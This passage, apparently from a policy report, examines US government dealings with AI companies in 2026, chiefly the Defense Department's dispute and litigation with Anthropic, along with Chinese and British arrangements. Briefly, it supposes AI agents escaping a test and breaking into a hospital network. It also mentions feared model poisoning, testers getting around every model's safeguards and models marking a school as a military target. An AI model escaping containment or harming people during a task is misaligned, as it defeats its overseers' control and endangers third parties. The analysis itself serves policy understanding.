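| US forces after 1991 | About 600,000 active-duty posts and half the warheads | The end of the Soviet threat | The weapons laboratories, with a new task |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | The effort to build intelligent machines | Missed goals, budget cuts, changes of leadership | DARPA and a larger computing programme |
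| NSA control of encryption, 1970s–2000 | Clipper and most export limits | Easy copying, business pressure, lawsuits | Interception, government codes and covert influence |

A fading threat explains the Swedish and American cuts of the 1990s, but not the other cases. Strategic Computing lost funding in 1986, while the Cold War was still going on, and the German navy lost priority to the army when German leaders felt more threatened. Both competed for money with something their governments considered more urgent.

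Programmes whose work recurred every year lasted much better than those with a single goal. Warheads keep ageing and foreign governments keep sending messages, while a plan to build an intelligent machine can miss its deadline and lose its supporters. Programmes also lasted better when nobody else could do the work. The weapons laboratories had no rivals, but by the 1990s university researchers and companies could design good encryption without the NSA.

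The agencies found it easier to maintain their own operations than to keep control over what others made. The NSA could listen to foreign radio signals without any company's cooperation. But to control commercial encryption, it needed manufacturers to agree to make weaker products, customers to buy them, and foreign competitors not to offer anything better.

These patterns come from a handful of cases whose outcomes are already known, and it is always possible to find a reason in hindsight why a programme had to end. Cases chosen because something ended also can't show how often build-ups end. That frequency depends partly on what the historian counts as an ending. Strategic Computing closed while DARPA's computing work grew, and the institute where Swedish bomb research took place continued for decades after that research ended.

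None of these technologies closely resembles frontier AI either. Governments were the only customers for battleships and warheads, whereas AI companies sell mostly to private customers. Encryption had a large private market, but one programmer could write it at home, while training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre. A few companies with large data centres are much easier to supervise than thousands of programmers, so the government has a better chance of controlling releases than the NSA had in the 1990s. This is partly why the Commerce Department was able to temporarily shut down Anthropic's models in 2026.

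The agencies' role as customers looks more secure than Strategic Computing was, because staff already use commercial models daily. Testing could also last, provided that government testers know things the companies don't. A crash programme to build one very advanced system would be more vulnerable to missed deadlines and a change of leadership. Control over releases is the most uncertain role, because it depends on only a few developers having the best models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them abroad as easily as they copied PGP, and a review before release would then do little more than give defenders a head start.

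## Who sets the terms when companies and the state disagree

People who expect the security agencies to stay in frontier AI and those who expect them to leave also disagree about whether a state can hold suppliers to its terms when it doesn't build the technology itself. During the Cold War, the government owned the bomb factories and could hire another company to run them. In 2026, the Defense Department tried to impose its terms on Anthropic, which owned the models the department wanted to use.

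### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

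Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its policy. It also couldn't see the department's prompts, so it might never have learned of a breach.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil portal. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read, and a model could turn them into a profile of each person.

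The demand for "all lawful uses" in practice lets the department's own lawyers decide most of the doubtful cases, though it sounds modest because no contract can authorise a crime. In his half of the assessment written with Horowitz, Nguyen separates the question of who controls a system after delivery from what the government may lawfully do with it. He thinks the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should settle the second question.

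The department had a serious case. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a vendor able to withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. As an example, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer. But the department would have needed to call only about a use the contract otherwise banned, and it could have bought a different model for that job.

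### From ultimatum to designation

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its limits on use.

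It is doubtful whether the act's power to put government orders first can also remove limits from a contract. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. An order might have forced the company to deliver a model it already had, but retraining a model to behave differently would have required new work from engineers who might object or resign. Hegseth didn't test any of this, because he carried out the other threat.

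Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which work for the Defense Department and supply Anthropic with computing power. Losing them would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing its defence contract.

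Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for dangerous nuclear questions, sent the company stop-work orders. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

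The department's conduct was less consistent than its statements. On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic in a memorandum as an unacceptable security threat. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The United States and Israel had begun their attack on Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays CNBC's reporting that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in that war even after the talks had collapsed.

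### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both suits on 9 March. The statutes are similar, but a few differences in wording proved important.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | Any executive agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
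| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Is malice necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the February orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had risen. She also thought it made little sense to threaten a company with a law for essential suppliers and then call it a danger. That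 point is weaker, since a government can consider a product valuable and its supplier unreliable.

The technical evidence favored Anthropic. A deployed Claude model doesn't change after delivery, and Anthropic can't reach into the department's systems to alter it or shut it down. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Testers could miss a deliberately planted rare fault, but the same is true of any supplier's model. As Lin noted, the government conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than other models of its kind.

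Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but left the department free to choose another supplier for legitimate reasons.

The Washington court was more willing to trust the defence secretary. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. In the same order, reproduced in part by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court called the legal questions "novel and difficult". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block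 US Supply-Risk Label*.

In September, the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that Hegseth needed only a reasonable belief that Claude posed a risk, even if nobody at Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to two episodes. In one, an agency's researchers put questions to Claude and it would not answer them. In the other, Anthropic reportedly complained that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use.

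Lin had considered what appear to be the same two episodes and found them unpersuasive. The researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The objection was a remark that an unnamed executive made to another software company, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use. The courts therefore disagreed about how much proof to demand from a defence secretary in wartime, as well as about what two statutes mean.

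On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former senior national security officials, from administrations of both parties, supported the request. They warned that the ruling would let future administrations punish any company that fell out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly important legal question. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

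### The position at the end of 2026

Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor failed. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers conceded in the San Francisco case that contractors could use Claude for their other business, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop them using it under a general licence to write software for a military system. The second designation still bars Anthropic's products from work on the department's covered systems. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors who relied on Anthropic's models faced legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic won its appeal.

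Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, valuing the company at almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. His objections went beyond the two limits. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, even though weapons developers make up much of the department's supply chain.

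Anthropic had announced new rules on 8 October that seem to fit part of this complaint. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, the rules prohibit customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software, or to put weapons on drones. The article also describes tests in which the evaluation firm Vals AI asked leading models to mark military targets in satellite images. Claude Opus 4.5 marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its responses, while Opus 5.5, released less than a year later, did so in 92 per cent. When the testers showed Opus 5.5 photographs of a school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran, it marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of responses.

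These results weaken the department's claim that Claude might refuse to help in a war, and strengthen Anthropic's claim that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable", and they are also awkward for the company because its models readily did work close to what its written rules forbid.

### The no-disable clause and the Mythos exception

While the lawsuits continued, the administration wrote its preferred terms into NSPM-11, the June memorandum. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that there was "no other interpretation" than that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

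The no-disable clause instructs agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary has the capability to do any of the following to an AI system on which their staff depend:

- prevent its use;
- disable or degrade it;
- change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

The clause changes little for a model running inside a government network, because Anthropic already could not reach Claude there. It matters more for a service that runs on a company's own computers. A promise never to cut the service off would not fully satisfy the clause, because it covers what the company is able to do. The surest solution would be to give the agency its own copy of the model, but most developers would want to guard their models closely.

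The clause also doesn't oblige a company to sell its next model. An agency could keep the version it has, but after a year of rapid progress that version might be well behind what a foreign intelligence service can use. Nguyen points out that the clause doesn't settle the argument over lawful uses either, because a company could give up all control over a delivered system and still forbid certain uses in the contract.

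Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But the White House allowed agency heads to grant exceptions of up to one year where national security requires it, for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. An agency head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress or make clear whether an agency can grant a second exception when the first runs out.

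The exception fits the NSA's use of Mythos, which Breaking Defense describes as reported but not confirmed. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that had blacklisted Anthropic reportedly depended on the company for some of its most sensitive cyber work. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was handling it. Treating Mythos separately is reasonable if the danger lies in using Claude to run military operations, but harder to defend if he thinks Anthropic might poison its models.

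Much of the memorandum's effect will depend on how lawyers write it into contracts. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on federal procurement at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that officials would have to implement it company by company, and that she was waiting to see an actual clause. She saw the memorandum mainly as a response to dependence on single suppliers, and doubted that it would help the government in the Anthropic cases.

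### The export-control order

On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them on 30 June. The controls were the government's most abrupt move against Anthropic that year, and they were unrelated to its role as a customer. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, Harris and Cho write that the department "reportedly" imposed the controls, which suggests that even Congress's own analysts were relying on news accounts.

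The export control led to Anthropic's American customers losing the models too, probably because US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. A company that runs an online service doesn't usually know its customers' citizenship, and some of its own engineers may be foreign citizens. If it can't quickly separate permitted users from forbidden ones, the safest way to comply is to turn the model off for everyone.

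This kind of order is hard to challenge in time. Anthropic obtained its first injunction against the February orders 17 days after suing, which was fast for a federal court. A ruling on the June controls at the same speed would have come as the government was about to lift them. The NSA's encryption controls of the 1990s failed partly because programmers could copy the software abroad, but nobody outside Anthropic had a legitimate copy of these models to pass on.

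The order also hurt the state, because parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. Companies that relied on the models for cyber defence would have lost them too. The no-disable clause could not have prevented this, because it restricts suppliers and adversaries, and the interruption came from another part of the government. The controls are strong evidence that Washington can take a frontier model off the market at short notice. It is less clear how long it could keep one off, since the harm to American customers would grow each week.

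### What other companies agreed to

The department had other willing suppliers. On the evening of 27 February, hours after the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. By 1 May, eight companies, including xAI and Google, had agreements for classified networks, according to Harris and Cho.

Yet OpenAI's published terms look much like the ones Anthropic had fought over. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published on 8 July. They state that its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The third limit goes beyond the two that Anthropic had insisted on.

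A few things could explain why the department accepted these terms from one company and not the other. The contracts may define the limits more narrowly than the public statement does, for example by forbidding only surveillance that is already illegal. The word "direct" also might not cover a model that recommends a target to a human officer. Amodei took the harshest view, calling the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the department "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. The department may also have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public campaign for them, as Judge Lin concluded.

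OpenAI's wording suggests a practical compromise in which the state can say it may do anything lawful and the company can say certain uses are off limits. This can work until officials want to do something that is lawful but that the company has ruled out.

### People who work on both sides

Personal ties between the companies and the agencies grew even as the lawsuits went on. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, now leads OpenAI's strategic work on national security. Government experience helps a company understand what commanders need and recognise which objections come from a lawyer's caution rather than a real operational problem.

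In June 2025 the Army Reserve formed Detachment 201, a part-time unit for technology executives, and made four of them lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. They advise the Army on technology while keeping their civilian careers, so the Army gets expertise it couldn't hire at military pay. The arrangement also lets people with a stake in the industry see what the Army might want next.

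The conflict of interest is sharper in Project Meridian, which Hegseth commissioned in September 2026 to identify the military capabilities the country will need. Its leaders are Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX sells Grok to the department; Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the project breaks a law requiring federal advisory committees to be open and balanced. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the department to preserve the project's records while the case continues. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the study, told potential contributors that taking part would give them no advantage in winning contracts.

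These ties help the agencies and the industry keep working together, but they don't guarantee agreement. Amodei and Michael exchanged respectful emails and draft contracts for three months and still ended up in court.

### Who had the stronger hand

Over nine months the government threatened to compel Anthropic, banned it from federal work, tried to isolate it from contractors and designated it under two laws, but the company kept both limits in its terms. The Defense Department was more successful at doing without Claude. It had other suppliers, and by November Michael said it was not using the model for war activities. The change took longer than the 180 days Hegseth had planned, which ended on 1 September. Later that month the department was still preparing to move its classified work to other models. The San Francisco injunction may have contributed to the delay.

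Anthropic could hold out because most of its customers are private. Its 2025 defence agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 0.01 per cent of the company's value when it went public. A shipbuilder that sells only to the Navy couldn't have refused. Anthropic was more vulnerable to losing business customers who feared offending the government. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it about the ban, and it told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Harris and Cho also note a surge in public use of Claude, so the dispute brought it some customers too.

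Mutual dependence describes the Mythos arrangement better than the relationship as a whole. The NSA wanted a capability it apparently couldn't get elsewhere, and Anthropic wanted to remain useful to a government that could take its models off the market. That bargain depends on Anthropic's lead in finding software flaws. If two competitors matched Mythos, the agency would have less reason to grant an exception, and Anthropic would lose much of its influence. A company may therefore lose its leverage once competitors catch up, but the state can still exclude suppliers.

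These events make the agencies' involvement with the industry more likely to last, but their relationship with any one company less likely to. Officials now have several suppliers on classified networks and standard terms for dropping one. They may also have a lasting legal precedent. If the Washington ruling survives, later presidents will be able to exclude an American supplier without proving malice, and Higgs ranked court decisions as the most durable gains a government makes in a crisis. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of one of its leading AI companies. Other companies could respond by avoiding defence work or keeping their objections private, and in either case officials would learn little about the faults of the models they buy.

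Congress could remove much of the original disagreement. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and Nguyen wants lawmakers to set the limits on domestic surveillance. If a statute banned mass surveillance with AI and set conditions for autonomous weapons, the phrase "all lawful uses" would already include both limits. The department could then accept them without giving a supplier a veto.

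## How China and Britain organise the same roles

Forecasts about the American arrangements also depend on whether standing involvement results from rivalry between states or from each country's institutions. If rivalry is enough, China should resemble the United States, and countries outside the race should do less. China's ruling party has spent two decades trying to bring civilian companies closer to the armed forces. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, since London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, yet its testing institute has a much larger budget than CAISI, its American counterpart.

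### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each strengthens the other. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the main aim has been to give the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, access to civilian technology and to make the old defence suppliers compete. Chinese officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but the CSET study finds no change in the goals.

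In China, party and state bodies share the work. Xi Jinping chairs both the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army, and a party commission on military-civil fusion, founded in 2017. The industry ministry oversees seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence.

The Cyberspace Administration, which is both a party and a state office, controls the release of AI services to the Chinese public. Since 2023, many developers have had to assess and register these services before launch. A 2024 technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, many of them about political content. These rules control releases much more firmly than the American order does, but their main purpose is censorship rather than testing whether a model can hack into a power station.

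Several laws also require companies to help the security agencies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Lawyers disagree about how far that duty extends, particularly abroad, but a Chinese company would have little chance of challenging a demand in court as Anthropic did. Rules from 2021 require makers of software and network equipment to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Western researchers have found that the reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. The American government has no comparable right to learn of flaws in a company's products.

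Companies don't always do what the state expects. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that runs on a vast number of servers, and followed normal industry practice by telling the foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry, without going to court, suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

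### Who sells AI to the Chinese armed forces

McFaul and colleagues tested the doctrine against 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won contracts and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Number | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
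| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that declare no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that declare no state ownership made up most of the suppliers and won 764 contracts, the most of any group, but state-owned companies took about 63 per cent of the published value. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won the most contracts, 92, just ahead of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, with 90. Of the 15 most successful organisations, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. iFlytek Digital, which sells speech and translation systems, was the only company without declared state ownership to win at least 20 contracts. Another newcomer, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA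 a complete military drone, which state-owned companies had almost always supplied.

These results fall well short of a fully fused economy. State-owned companies are still sheltered from competition for major weapons, and new suppliers face high barriers. McFaul and colleagues also can't tell whether the policy brought in the newcomers or they came because China's technology industry had grown.

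The sample leaves out classified contracts, and many companies that declare no state ownership probably have hidden ties to the state. "AI-related" covers drones, simulators and logistics software as well as language models. The notices that listed a price totalled $535.5 million over two years, less than the $800 million combined ceiling of the Defense Department's four agreements of July 2025. Neither figure measures what a country's armed forces spend on AI.

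A later CSET study, described in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, found that the PLA's requests include systems to predict social unrest and identify the political views of foreign populations. Many have short deadlines, which suit quick and fairly cheap experiments. The PLA looks more like a customer trying out what is already available than the leader of a crash programme to build one decisive system.

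### China's leading AI companies

The contract data end just before January 2025, when a new model made DeepSeek famous outside China. In June 2026, The Cairo Review reported no evidence that Chinese AI developers were deeply involved in military work, and contrasted them with Anthropic, whose engineers were working inside the NSA. It described Beijing's approach as "state steering", in which the government directs companies through computing power, purchasing, standards and registration, but avoids taking them over because they need talented staff, commercial customers and some freedom to experiment.

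New evidence appeared in November in a joint report from two Republican-led committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records they cite:

- In October 2024, the PLA asked for models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to run on a military office network.
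- In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacks on computers. It wanted the model to support "intelligent attack".

The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

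The procurement records are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but weaker evidence that the developers are helping it. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so the PLA can download a model and hire someone else to install it. A private company from Taiyuan that isn't known as a model developer has won some of the largest contracts for fitting DeepSeek into military systems. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. Military use of a model therefore doesn't prove that its developer is cooperating. Only the visits point to direct contact with a leading developer, and a few visits could mean anything from a sales call to a joint project.

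In June 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which now has 188 names (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). Congress wrote the listing rules to include companies that contribute to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion, so a company doesn't have to belong to the PLA to be listed.

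The Chinese state's role as a funder is clearer. The House Homeland Security Committee says state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. It also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would extend its control over releases beyond political content to national security.

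### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government set up a task force on advanced AI, gave it £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the task force became the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

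In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most of the security work had begun under the old name, but the change brought the institute closer to other government security bodies, through a team on criminal misuse shared with the interior ministry and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public, and with a separate laboratory for AI security research in which GCHQ is a partner.

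Britain divides the work in almost the opposite way to the United States. A civilian office leads the tests, and British security agencies contribute secret information and expertise. Under the American order, the NSA's director makes the main decision.

The institute can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. In 2023 several developers promised access before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not provided it. Relations then improved, and in late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with both companies and with Google DeepMind. These memoranda are not binding, and the institute has no power to delay a release. It also depends on the US government's goodwill, as the White House's request to delay the institute's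 access to new models showed.

The institute can't compel anyone, so it relies on being useful. It gives away Inspect, a software toolkit for testing models, and publishes its methods and some of its results. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined, though the best safeguards now took much longer to defeat. It withholds details that would help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets, but outsiders can still repeat many of its tests, which they can't do with the NSA's benchmark.

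In late 2026 the institute still had no statute of its own, unlike GCHQ, which has had a statutory basis since 1994. Ministers could therefore close or merge the institute without asking Parliament. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said a new law would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a separate public body, but the government had not introduced that law by the autumn of 2026.

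### Three countries, five markers

The table applies the five markers of a standing institution to the arrangement in each country that comes closest to one.

| Marker | China: fusion policy and military buying | Britain: AI Security Institute | United States: NSA's AI Security Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal charter | Partly: a party commission, with statutes that require companies to assist | Partly: a ministerial decision | Yes: statute |
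| Own budget line | Unclear: military AI spending is mostly secret | Partly: about $80 million a year within a ministry's budget | Unclear: the NSA's budget is secret |
| Career staff | Yes: officers, state-owned companies and defence universities | Partly: civil servants, many on fixed-term contracts | Yes: NSA staff |
| Routine duties | Yes: regular purchases | Yes: tests and publications | Yes: security guidance and work with industry |
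| Survival | Partly: from Hu to Xi, under the same ruling party | Yes: from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024 | Yes: from Biden to Trump |

All three countries have something close to a standing role, which suggests that the technology puts similar pressure on governments with very different politics. But the bodies in charge and their powers differ a great deal. China gives an internet regulator control over public releases. Britain controls no releases, and the United States lets an intelligence agency label a commercial model but gives it no formal power to block one. China built on its ruling party's existing control over what people could publish online, while Britain had little power over companies based in California and needed an office they would be willing to work with.

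Three cases can't settle the question, especially since they influenced one another. The American and British institutes began within days of each other in November 2023 and cooperated closely. Britain also faces Chinese and Russian spying, so it isn't a clear example of a state without rivals. Still, ministers founded the British institute because of what the newest models might do, and they invited China to the Bletchley summit.

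### Whether each build-up justifies the other

In a security dilemma, one state takes a step to protect itself, and another sees that step as a threat and responds in a way that seems to prove the first state right. The Cairo Review applies this idea from international relations to AI. Chinese analysts treat Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, and its engineers' work at the NSA, as proof that Washington will put national security above any company's values. American analysts often conclude from China's steering of its AI developers that Beijing has nationalised them in all but name.

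Some of the evidence fits this account. An earlier CSET study found that the PLA regards the United States as a "strong enemy" but also as a role model for AI, so the Chinese military can see an American programme as both a threat and an example to follow. Chinese commentators argue that tighter American controls will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee uses Chinese state support as a reason for American action. It also cites an American developer's claim that Zhipu's latest model can build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but American standards officials also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks.

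The order of events does not fit easily with the idea that each side's build-up caused the other's. Hu announced military-civil fusion in 2007, long before any government worried about frontier models. An American model caused the alarm that led to Executive Order 14409, and Britain began testing without a developer of its own to protect. Rivalry explains export controls, the concern over distillation and much of the language in official speeches better than it explains why governments started testing. It could also prolong a role that began for other reasons, because officials can cite the other side's activity to defend their budgets.

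A stricter test would be whether one government reduced its involvement when the other did. If Beijing loosened its control over its developers and American agencies stayed as involved as before, the rivalry would look more like a justification for their involvement than a cause of it. Researchers do not yet have such a case to study from either country.

### What the US-China talks could change

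The American and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on AI dangers in 2023, in Woodside, California. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed the risk of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Beijing saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed both governments.

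At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the contacts, so for now economic officials are in charge rather than generals or intelligence chiefs.

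The channel could interrupt the security dilemma in one specific situation. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Beijing might take this for an attack by the NSA, and a quick, credible warning could prevent retaliation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy, sets out what the channel would need:

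1. Each government makes its main AI companies report serious incidents at home.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.
3. Technical staff run the channel, perhaps at existing safety institutes or new regulators.

Little of this was in place by late 2026. American companies still reported incidents voluntarily. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An attacker also has good reason to describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident, so a warning would help only if the other side could check some of it.

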